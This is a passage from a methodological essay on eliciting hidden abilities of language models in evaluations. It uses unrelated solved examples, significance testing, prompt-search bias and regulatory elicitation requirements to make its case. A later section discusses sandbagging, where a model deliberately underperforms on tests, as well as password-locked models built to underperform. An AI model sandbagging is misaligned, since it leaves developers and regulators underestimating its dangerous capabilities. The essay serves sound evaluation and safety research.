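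However, the researchers fine-tuned BERT with the random text already attached, so its parameters could adapt to that text. Prompting a model doesn't change its parameters. The effect was also much smaller in RoBERTa, a related model, whose score rose from 52.1 to 53.6 with random tokens. The study shows why the control is necessary, but we can't use it to predict how much meaningless text would help in a prompt.

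Without training the models, Shi, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains*, put a long row of slashes before mathematics questions and compared the scores of six models on two tests. All 12 averages rose, by 0.2 to 5.2 points. The largest rise was on a test with only 30 problems, where 5.2 points is fewer than two problems. The effect also depended on the row's length and position, so the tester should try several lengths and report all the results.

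In the runners case, the meaningless text leaves the score at 27%, so extra length can't explain the remaining 19-point gain. Individual answers may still have changed. Perhaps 15 puzzles went from wrong to right and 15 from right to wrong. These counts are worth recording because they show how many answers an irrelevant change to the prompt can flip.

The next prompt has the same layout as the baker's problem but nothing to solve. Its options are four random words, the question asks for the word next to B, and the last line gives the answer in the required form. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) used a related control when testing models on judging whether a text is positive or negative. They replaced some of the example texts with neutral facts, for example that the sun rises in the east.

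Since the model may copy the example's letter, the tester makes four versions of the example, ending in A, B, C and D, and uses each for a quarter of the puzzles. The baker's problem also needs four such versions. With the format-only example, the model gets 58 puzzles right, four more than with no example, and that difference could easily be luck. Learning the answer format therefore explains little of the gain. But the format-only example contains no worked steps, so the baker's solution may still have helped by getting the model to write out its reasoning.

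### Count the puzzles that changed

With the corrected scorer, the baker's problem raised the number of right answers from 54 to 92. The tester compares the two answers to each puzzle to find out whether the increase could be luck.

| | Right with the baker's problem | Wrong with the baker's problem |
|---|---|---|
| Right without an example | 40 | 14 |
| Wrong without an example | 52 | 94 |

The example fixed 52 answers and broke 14, for a net gain of 38 puzzles, or 19 points. If it made no real difference, each changed answer would be equally likely to go either way, so one would expect about 33 of each. McNemar's test measures how far the counts are from an even split, where b is the number of fixed answers and c the number of broken ones:

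χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (52 − 14)² / (52 + 14) = 1,444 / 66 ≈ 21.9

The formula leaves out the 134 puzzles with the same result both times, because they contain no information about the difference. If the example had no effect, a value above 3.84 would occur about 5% of the time, and a value of 21.9 or higher less than once in 100,000 times. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses a slightly more cautious version that subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring it, which gives 20.7 here. If only a few answers change, calculating the coin-toss probability exactly is better, as *MameLoshnLM* (2026) does.

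The tester should also report how uncertain the size of the gain is. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends calculating the standard error, the typical size of a chance error, from the differences on individual questions. Here it is 3.8 points, so a 95% confidence interval runs from about 11.5 to 26.5 points. Treating the two runs as if they used different puzzles would give a standard error of 4.7 points, because differences in puzzle difficulty would add to the apparent noise.

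These calculations assume the puzzles are independent. If the tester had written 50 races and asked four questions about each, a model that misread one race might get all four questions wrong. Miller found that accounting for this kind of grouping made the standard error about three times as large on a reading test with several questions per passage. With a standard error that large, even a 19-point gain could be due to chance.

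The four counts also suggest that the model's earlier answers were not pure guesses. Of the 54 puzzles it got right without an example, 74% stayed right with the baker's problem as the example, while only 36% of the 146 it got wrong became right. If the earlier answers had been pure guesses, these two shares should be about equal. Either the model could already partly solve some puzzles, even though its total was close to chance, or it favours the same letters in both prompts. Shuffling the options and repeating the test would help show which explanation is right.

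### Try an instruction or a fixed opening

The gain is now too large to be due to chance, and neither the format nor the extra text explains it. The strict claim also requires that the model fail under every reasonable prompt, so the tester tries an instruction that names the procedure without explaining how to work out the runners' order: "Write down the order of the runners before you choose an option."

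If this instruction also raises the score to about 46%, the model can order runners without the baker's problem, so the strict claim is false. The original test would still have missed the ability. If the score stays near 27%, the tester has ruled out one instruction and should try a few others.

A model that ignores an instruction to reason may still reason well if its reply starts the right way, as it did when Wang and colleagues fixed the first two tokens. The tester therefore checks how the model's successful replies to the baker prompt begin. If many begin with "Let's go through the clues", the tester removes the baker's problem and starts every reply with those words. A score of about 46% would suggest that the example helped mainly by changing the opening. The opening should fit any puzzle, because one that names the runners in order would give away part of the solution.

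### Check whether the example taught a method

If no instruction or opening works, the model may have learned something from the baker's solution. To test this, the tester keeps the final answer but makes the reasoning wrong: 4 + 12 = 16, and 16 + 2 = 18, so 18 rolls are left. If the score stays near 46%, the model does not need correct reasoning in the example, so it probably did not learn a method from the baker's calculation.

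Wang, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, ran this kind of test by putting solved arithmetic problems before other ones. One example asks how many chocolates two sisters have left if they start with 32 and 42 and eat 35. The altered solution subtracts 32 from 42, uses an unexplained 6 and still gives the right answer, 39. The table shows the scores of text-davinci-002 on 800 problems.

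| Examples in the prompt | Score |
|---|---|
| Answers without reasoning | 15.4% |
| Correct reasoning | 48.5% |
| Wrong reasoning | 39.5% |
| Steps in a scrambled order | 23.1% |
| Steps unrelated to the example's question | 11.0% |

Examples with wrong reasoning produced nearly three quarters of the gain that examples with correct reasoning did. The researchers suggest that the model had already learned to reason in its original training, and that the examples mainly showed it what a solution should look like.

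Correct reasoning still mattered. Of the 196 problems that the model got right with only one kind of example, it solved 134 with correct reasoning and 62 with wrong reasoning. McNemar's test gives (134 − 62)² / 196 ≈ 26.4, so the nine-point difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

In the runners case, a lower score with wrong reasoning would be harder to interpret than an unchanged one, because the model might have needed the correct steps or might have imitated the faulty ones. A score well below the 29% from the format-only example would suggest that the faulty steps did harm. The number of examples should also stay the same. *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought* (2025) reports that four or five faulty examples hardly affected accuracy, while 40 cut it by nearly half.

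The tester then replaces the baker's problem with a solved puzzle about runners that is not among the 200. This example shows how to order runners, yet the model gets only four more puzzles right than with the baker's problem. That difference of two percentage points is too small to show that one example helps more than the other. If the model had lacked a method, the solved puzzle should have helped much more than a calculation about bread, so it is less likely that the model learned the method from the prompt.

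It would also help to check whether both examples fixed the same puzzles. If the two sets of right answers were unrelated, the model would get about 44 puzzles right with both examples. An overlap of 80 would suggest that the examples work in a similar way, or at least that some puzzles are much easier than others.

The one solved puzzle about runners may be a poor example, and the model might score above 48% with a better one. Qiu and colleagues found that some models did worse with correct examples of the target task than with no examples, if the examples were worded differently from the test questions. One such example was "I can't say this film is wonderful", correctly labelled as negative. The tester should therefore try several solved puzzles, and could also fine-tune the model on such puzzles and measure EDL to estimate how much it still has to learn.

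### Ask many times without an example

A model may be able to solve a puzzle but start on the right path in only one reply out of five. A single zero-shot answer would usually miss this ability. The tester therefore asks for 20 replies to each puzzle, without any example and with the usual randomness in word choice.

It is more informative to count the right replies to each puzzle than to check whether any of the 20 is right, since blind guessing among four options would produce at least one right reply 99.7% of the time. A model that guesses gets about 5 out of 20 right, and it gets 10 or more right on only 1.4% of puzzles, or about 3 of the 200. If the model gets 10 or more right on 60 puzzles, it can often solve them without help, and the baker's problem only made good replies more common. If hardly any puzzle reaches 10, the ability does not show under the plain prompt even with many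 attempts. A model that strongly prefers one letter could also reach 10 on many puzzles, so the options should be in a new order each time.

Repeating the baker prompt 20 times shows which of the 52 fixed answers are reliable. Repetition also makes the average scores more precise, within limits. In Miller's example, collecting four answers per question halves the variance of the score (the square of its standard error), but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds, because the score also depends on which questions happened to be chosen. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce the noise, since this changes the model's behaviour and can bias the score.

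### Correct for searching

All the tests so far assume that the tester chose the baker's problem before seeing any results. But people often try many examples and report the one that worked best. Suppose the tester tried one example from each of 50 source tasks, and none had any real effect. If a useless example changes 66 answers at random, its measured gain has a standard error of √66 / 200, or about 4 points. Some of the 50 examples will therefore seem to help by luck, and the best one will seem to help a lot.

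*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives a formula for this effect. If the candidates are useless and their errors are independent, the expected measured gain of the best one is the standard error times a number κ that grows with the number of candidates.

| Examples tried | κ | Expected gain of the best, if all are useless |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points |
| 4 | 1.03 | 4 points |
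| 16 | 1.77 | 7 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 9 points |

A nine-point gain could mean 42 fixed answers and 24 broken ones. McNemar's test gives a statistic of 4.9 for these counts, above the usual threshold of 3.84, so the highest-scoring useless example would appear to work. The test is valid only if the tester chose the example without looking at results on the same puzzles.

Nine points is probably somewhat too high, because the tester measures all 50 gains from the same zero-shot run, so the errors are not independent. In Hu and Tang's experiments with rewritten instructions, roughly half the error variance was specific to each candidate, and the candidates shared the rest. With a similar split here, searching would add 6 to 7 points on average, but an unlucky zero-shot run would make all 50 examples look helpful. Searching may also have inflated Liu and colleagues' largest reported gain, 12.3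 points, since it was the best result from 25 pairings.

The 19-point gain in the runners case is too large for a search through 50 examples to explain, though searching may have exaggerated it. The tester can avoid this exaggeration by choosing the example on one set of questions and testing it on another. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) gives the same advice to researchers who compare several prompts for labelling texts. The tester tries all 50 examples on the original puzzles, keeps the best one, and writes 200 new puzzles. The model answers these with and without the chosen example, and the tester applies McNemar's test to the new answers only. If the gain on the new puzzles is 12 points, the tester reports a 12-point gain.

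Li and colleagues followed this procedure with their robot, choosing demonstrations using one set of starting positions and testing them from others. In the first stage, the success rate ranged from 30% to 100% depending on which five demonstrations the robot had. Each rate came from only ten attempts, and chance could account for 73% to 100% of the variance, so the range did not show that the choice of demonstrations was decisive. The chosen demonstrations still helped from the new positions, so the search had found a real difference.

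The set of questions used for choosing and the set used for checking both need to be large. Hu and Tang let models rewrite their own instructions over several rounds and kept whatever scored best. With 16 questions for choosing, the final scores on those questions were 13 to 20 points higher than on new ones. With 256, they were 1 to 5 points higher. Checking the gain on 64 fresh questions removed the bias on average, but a single estimate was still off by about 6 points.

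If new questions are unavailable, a statistical correction can replace the second set. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) provides one that allows for related errors among the candidates. The correction requires the results for all 50 examples, so the tester should keep them all, including those for the examples that failed.

If the gain recurs on the new puzzles, and no instruction, opening or repeated sampling matches it, the baker's problem comes as close to meeting the strict claim as a limited list of prompts allows. The ability would still be modest, because a model could score 46% by solving only 28% of the puzzles and guessing blindly on the rest.

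## What this means for people who evaluate models

The tester in the runners case already had a prompt that seemed to work. More often, all of an evaluator's prompts have failed, and the evaluator has to decide whether the model lacks the ability. This decision matters most when the ability is dangerous, because a developer may release a model on the grounds that it can't, for example, plan a cyberattack.

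### What a hundred failures can show

Suppose an evaluator draws 100 prompts at random from a large pool, and none of them gets the model to do the task. If a share p of the pool would work, the chance of 100 failures in a row is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. That chance is 5% when p is about 3%, so the evaluator can conclude with 95% confidence that at most about 3% of the pool would work. After 1,000 failures in a row, the limit is about 0.3%.

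Even if only a small share of the prompts work, someone who keeps trying can find one. If 1% work, 100 random prompts will all fail 37% of the time, but a person who tries 1,000 from the same pool will almost certainly find one that works.

The calculation also assumes that the prompts are independent. If the evaluator wrote ten instructions and reworded each one ten times, the versions of an instruction will probably succeed or fail together. The 100 prompts then provide little more evidence than ten would, and after ten failures, 26% of the pool could still work.

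The most serious limitation is that the result applies only to the pool of prompts the evaluator drew from. That pool usually contains instructions for the task and perhaps solved examples of it. It doesn't contain a solved problem about bread rolls, so the 100 failures are no evidence about what that problem would do, and 1,000 more failures from the same pool wouldn't be either. The evaluator would also have to draw from a second pool, made up of solved problems from other tasks. If 20 of those failed, the limit for the second pool would be about 14%. Even then, the result would cover only the source tasks that the evaluator had thought to include.

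### Errors in both directions

Nobody can fully measure the elicitation gap between a model's test score and its best possible score, because nobody knows the best possible prompt. Researchers can only compare the test score with the best score anyone has found, which gives a minimum for the gap. In the runners case, the gap was at least 19 points.

An evaluation can greatly underestimate a model's abilities. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, cites research in which better elicitation improved performance as much as training with 5 to 20 times more computing power. If an evaluator overlooks such a gap, a developer may release a dangerous model with too few safeguards.

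Evaluators can also overstate what a model can do. If they try many examples and report the best score without checking it on new questions, part of that score is luck. Even a real gain can mislead if users won't get it. Suppose a hospital buys a scheduling assistant because it put appointments in the right order 46% of the time when the tester placed a bread problem before every request. Staff who type plain requests may get the right order only 27% of the time.

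METR, a nonprofit that tests how much AI models can do on their own, warns that evaluators who follow its method may miss a limitation that is easy to fix, or treat a real limitation as if it were easy to fix.

Which score to report therefore depends on how it will be used. The hospital needs the score for the prompts its staff will use, while a developer assessing the risk of misuse needs the score a determined attacker could reach. An evaluator can publish both, along with the prompts that produced them.

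### Comparing models

The prompt can distort results even when evaluators only want to know which of two models is better. In 2024, Hu and Frank found that demanding test formats lowered the scores of smaller models most. For instance, writing out an answer is harder than choosing from given options, even if the question is the same. A large model's lead may therefore partly reflect how well it copes with the format. The models Hu and Frank tested are now old, but the same problem can arise with any two models that differ in how well they handle the format.

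In Chatterjee and colleagues' results, an example from another task helped the small model most when the models answered freely, but this advantage disappeared with forced choice. The free-answer result fits the expectation that such examples help small models most because they show what an answer looks like.

In Liu and colleagues' newer experiments, examples mostly widened the gap between large and small models. With one set of logic examples, Gemma 3 27B's lead over the 4B version on ordering puzzles grew by almost 29 points. But the Qwen3 results showed that size doesn't reliably predict how much a model gains from examples.

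Giving every model the same example, or no example, can therefore favour some models. It is probably fairer to try the same list of prompts on every model, pick each model's best prompt on one set of questions, and compare the models on another set. The list may still suit one company's models better than another's, so the evaluator should publish the zero-shot scores too.

### What academic papers report

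Readers can judge a reported failure only if they know what the researchers tried. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, May 2026, revised September 2026) examines how often academic papers provide this information. Gringras and Salahshoor started with 112,303 records and identified 18,574 papers that tested named language models in fields such as medicine, law, programming and education. Nearly all the papers appeared between January 2022 and April 2026.

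The researchers used a language model to extract the details and checked a sample by hand. They could get the full text of 4,766 papers. The table shows how many of these reported each detail, counting only papers to which that detail applied.

| Detail | Share of papers reporting it |
|---|---|
| Prompting strategy | 71.9% |
| Whether the model's reasoning mode was on | 21.2% |
| Date of the test | 18.4% |
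| Whether the model could use tools | 5.6% |
| Every setting that applied | 1.2% |

Reporting has improved slowly. The share of papers that reported every applicable setting rose from 0.6% in 2023 to 3.0% in 2026. Abstracts contain even less detail, and only 2.2% of abstracts about models with a reasoning mode state whether it was on.

A paper can name its strategy as "zero-shot" without printing the prompt, so the figure of 71.9% is less reassuring than it looks. Gringras and Salahshoor cite an earlier audit in which 49.1% of 159 medical papers in leading journals gave the exact prompt. Their own audit has no separate category for where demonstrations came from, so readers can't tell from it how many researchers have tried examples from other tasks.

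A team that describes one prompt may have tried 50, so poor reporting doesn't prove poor testing. But readers can't work out how much the failures rule out unless they know how many prompts failed and what kind they were.

Gringras and Salahshoor also estimate that 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general, well beyond the models tested. The median paper's best model was 10.45 points behind the best available one on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The researchers describe this gap as almost one generation of models. But most papers don't give a test date, so the researchers usually assumed that testing happened six months before publication. Among the 746 papers with a stated test date and a model the researchers could rate, the median gap was only 3.5 points.

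Gringras and Salahshoor found no significant difference between papers with negative and positive conclusions in how far the tested models were behind the best available. If outdated models were the main reason for reported failures, the papers with negative conclusions should have tested models that were further behind.

They also illustrate how the effects of weak elicitation could compound. Starting from a score of 80.8% on a programming test, they multiply the effects of nine changes, such as using a weaker model or removing its tools, and arrive at 9.9%. This figure isn't a measurement of the elicitation gap, because six of the nine effects are estimates and the other three come from comparisons that also switched to a different model. Multiplying the effects also assumes they are independent, which the researchers acknowledge is a simplification.

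### When a low score can limit the risk

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* sets out what must be true before a developer can treat an elicited score as an upper limit on what a model will do in use.

Part of an evaluator's job is to account for people who misuse the model. A red team plays the attacker and tries to get dangerous results from it. The team's estimate of the most the model can do holds if the team is at least as capable as the likely attackers. An example from an unrelated task would make that estimate too low only if an attacker found the example and the team didn't.

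A developer also has to allow for ordinary inputs that bring out a dangerous ability by accident. For instance, if a conversation starts with arithmetic homework, the solved problems might have the same effect as the baker's problem did. Most of the essay is about this kind of risk.

The argument for relying on prompts uses a "helpful-only" model, which developers have trained to help with any request, including dangerous ones. It has three premises:

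1. The developer has listed the ways in which the model might do worse in the test than in use. Redwood's examples are sandbagging (doing badly on purpose), reluctance to cause harm, and writing what a person would write instead of finding the best solution.
2. Helpful-only training removes most of these behaviours. This works for behaviours that also occur during training. If the training includes some dangerous tasks, for example, it will probably remove the reluctance to do them.
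3. The behaviours that remain are unlikely.

An unexpected source task would make the first premise false, because a developer wouldn't think to list "skips steps unless the prompt contains a solved problem" before seeing an example of it. The argument could still hold because of the second premise, if the model also skipped steps during training and the training corrected this. But if most training conversations contained worked solutions, the model might rarely have skipped steps, leaving little for the training to correct.

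The third premise wouldn't help much, because Redwood's evidence for it is about sandbagging. A developer can check whether the model can come up with a sandbagging strategy, whether its scores fit the trend set by earlier models, and whether it fails tasks that should be easy for it. A model that merely lacks a cue could pass all three checks. It has no strategy to discover, and if earlier models lacked the same cue, its score would fit the trend.

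The argument for fine-tuning has different premises:

1. If the model does worse than it could on the test questions, it also does so on the training questions.
2. The training penalizes this.
3. Training removes the behaviour it penalizes.

An unexpected source task is less of a threat to this argument. If the developer trains the model on other puzzles about runners, the model will fail those too, and training on the right answers can correct the failure without anyone having to think of the baker's problem. Redwood adds that training should need few examples if little information separates the test from the situation in which the model succeeds. That condition probably holds here because the baker's problem is short.

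Each of these premises can still fail. Redwood imagines a developer who splits ten dangerous tasks evenly between training and testing. If a model underperforms on only one of the ten, that task may not be in the training set. The second premise fails if people can't demonstrate the best way for a model to do the task. On one set of research problems, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did, so imitating the humans might have made the agents worse. The third may fail if the developer can get only a few demonstrations.

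For simplicity, Redwood discusses only sandbagging in detail and expects similar arguments to cover other causes. A missing cue should be easier to fix than sandbagging because the model isn't resisting the training. But it may be harder to anticipate, since developers have a more obvious reason to worry about a model hiding its abilities than to wonder what effect a bread problem would have.

Redwood recommends trying elicitation methods on models built to underperform, as Greenblatt and colleagues did with their password-locked models. To test whether a method would miss a case like the runners, researchers could train a model to solve ordering puzzles only after it sees a worked solution to an unrelated problem. They could then ask evaluators who don't know this to estimate the model's ability.

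### What evaluators and regulators ask for

METR (2024) published guidelines that tell evaluators to improve a model's performance on one set of tasks and then measure it on another. Evaluators sort the remaining failures into three groups:

- Spurious failures have an easy fix that works on nearly all tasks. Examples include a refusal, a badly formatted answer or a bug. Evaluators should fix these even if they first appear in the final test, or count the attempt as a success.
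- Real failures have no obvious fix. Evaluators should try to reduce them on the first set of tasks, but leave any that appear in the final test.
- Tradeoffs have a fix that helps on some tasks and may do harm on others. Evaluators can treat them as spurious, or fix what they can on the first set and leave the rest.

The runners puzzle shows a weakness in this scheme, because an evaluator can only sort failures by the fixes already known. METR lists difficulty with unavoidable logic as a real failure, so an evaluator who had never tried the baker's problem as an example would probably leave the model's wrong answers in the score. Once someone discovers that the example helps, the same wrong answers look spurious if it helps on nearly all tasks, or like a tradeoff if it helps with puzzles and hurts arithmetic.

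METR says evaluators should declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. It doesn't expect them to find every fix. METR acknowledges in a footnote that another team might try 100 strategies and find one that produces a large gain within a week, but evaluators don't have to rule this out. METR calls its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". The recommendations cover fine-tuning, tools and step-by-step reasoning, but don't mention examples from other tasks.

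METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, last updated in May 2026, describes how METR currently evaluates models. The staff first choose a scaffold (the software that gives the model tools and manages its work) and fix spurious failures on a small set of tasks. They then run the model six times on each task in a larger set, for about 1,000 runs in total. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks. This page doesn't mention examples from other tasks either.

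The AI Security Institute's techniques for improving a model's performance include prompting it to plan, giving it tools, picking the best of several answers, and having copies of the model criticize each other. Its staff follow a checklist that includes "exhausting prompt techniques" likely to improve performance. They can't try every such technique, so the result depends on which ones they consider. The institute's summary of the protocol doesn't mention worked examples from any task. The institute does ask researchers to report failed as well as successful attempts, which would help others see which kinds of prompt nobody has tried.

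Companies can use a voluntary code to help them comply with the European Union's AI Act. Independent experts prepared the code, which came out in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The code's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), applies to models that could pose risks on a very large scale. Companies that sign it agree to use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art and minimize the risk of underestimating a model. The suggested methods include fine-tuning, tools and prompt engineering.

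The chapter's appendix on evaluations doesn't mention examples from other tasks. "Prompt engineering" could include them, but a company could reasonably argue that they aren't yet an established technique. Another clause may matter more because it requires companies to at least match the elicitation skills of the people likely to misuse the model. If attackers started sharing unrelated examples that worked, evaluators would have to try them too.

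The appendix also says that evaluators need enough time, usually at least 20 business days. They should have access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards and, where appropriate, to its activations. They need the staff and budget to find bugs and refusals that artificially lower scores.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the published practices of eight developers with these requirements. It records measures such as flexible token limits and several attempts at each task. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that a regulator, the EU's AI Office, gained the power in August 2026 to evaluate general-purpose models itself, demand corrections and impose fines.

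Barnett and Thiergart (*Declare and Justify*, 2024) argue that regulators should require developers to state and defend the assumptions behind their evaluations, including the assumption that elicitation was adequate. They think developers can't yet justify many of these assumptions well. Applied to prompts, their proposal would at least require developers who claim that a model can't do a task to list the prompts evaluators tried and explain why those were enough.

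### Does fine-tuning make the search unnecessary?

Evaluators may not need to search for the right unrelated example if training a model on a few solutions would bring out a hidden ability anyway. This objection is strong because fine-tuning recovered abilities in Greenblatt and colleagues' locked models that ten solved examples in the prompt didn't, and because it doesn't require guessing the right source task. If an evaluator has good training examples, full access to the model and time to train it, fine-tuning should take priority.

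Many evaluators don't have all three. Some can only send prompts to a model and read the replies. Good solutions to dangerous tasks may also be expensive or risky to produce. Reinforcement learning needs only occasional successes, and an example from an unrelated task might help produce them, for instance by raising the success rate from zero to 5%.

Fine-tuning can also overstate what users could get from a model, because it may teach the ability instead of revealing it. If anyone can download the model and train it, the distinction matters less, since an attacker could do the same. If users can only send prompts, a fine-tuned score may be far above anything they could reach. An evaluator can teach less of the ability by training on tasks unlike the test, but that training may also fail to bring it out.

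A model's failure after careful fine-tuning is much better evidence that it lacks an ability than a failure after prompting alone. If the model succeeds after fine-tuning, users may or may not be able to get the same result with a prompt. Testing with a few examples from other tasks is an easy way to help find out.

### The cost of a small fixed set

Running a test of 200 short questions with each of five solved problems placed before every question takes 1,000 extra replies, which costs little for most models. The same five examples would add about 5,000 runs to METR's tests, some of which would take a human expert hours. The experiments with unrelated examples used short questions or brief robot tasks, so there is also little reason to expect one solved problem to still affect an agent after hundreds of steps. For long tasks, trying the examples on a small sample first would make more sense.

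An evaluator who samples only tasks the model has failed should also repeat those tasks without an example, because the model would succeed at some of them on a second attempt anyway.

Five examples can detect a common effect but will probably miss a rare one. If half of all source tasks would help, the chance that five random examples all fail is about 3%. If only one in 20 would help, the chance is 77%. After five failures, as many as 45% of source tasks could still help (at 95% confidence), and the evaluator would need 59 failures to lower this limit to 5%.

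Testing a small set of examples from other tasks may still be worthwhile, because gains may not usually depend on finding a rare example. The subject of the examples hardly mattered for Gemma 3 27B's gains on ordering puzzles. If that pattern is common, a handful of varied examples would catch most of the gains. However, the evidence comes mainly from one model and one benchmark, and other models did worse with some of the same examples.

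The evaluator should still use new questions to check any gain. If each of five useless examples has a 2.5% chance of producing a statistically significant gain, the chance that at least one does is about 12%.

Using the same five examples for every model would make results easier to compare over time. The evaluator should choose them before seeing any scores and vary their subjects, answer formats and reasoning procedures. Keeping them private would be best, because a developer who knew them could train a model to do well on questions that follow those examples.

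Evaluators should try instructions and fixed openings first, since these take even less work and have sometimes produced larger gains. An evaluator with room for only ten more prompts might use five for these and five for the unrelated examples. If all ten fail, the report can list them so that readers can try others.
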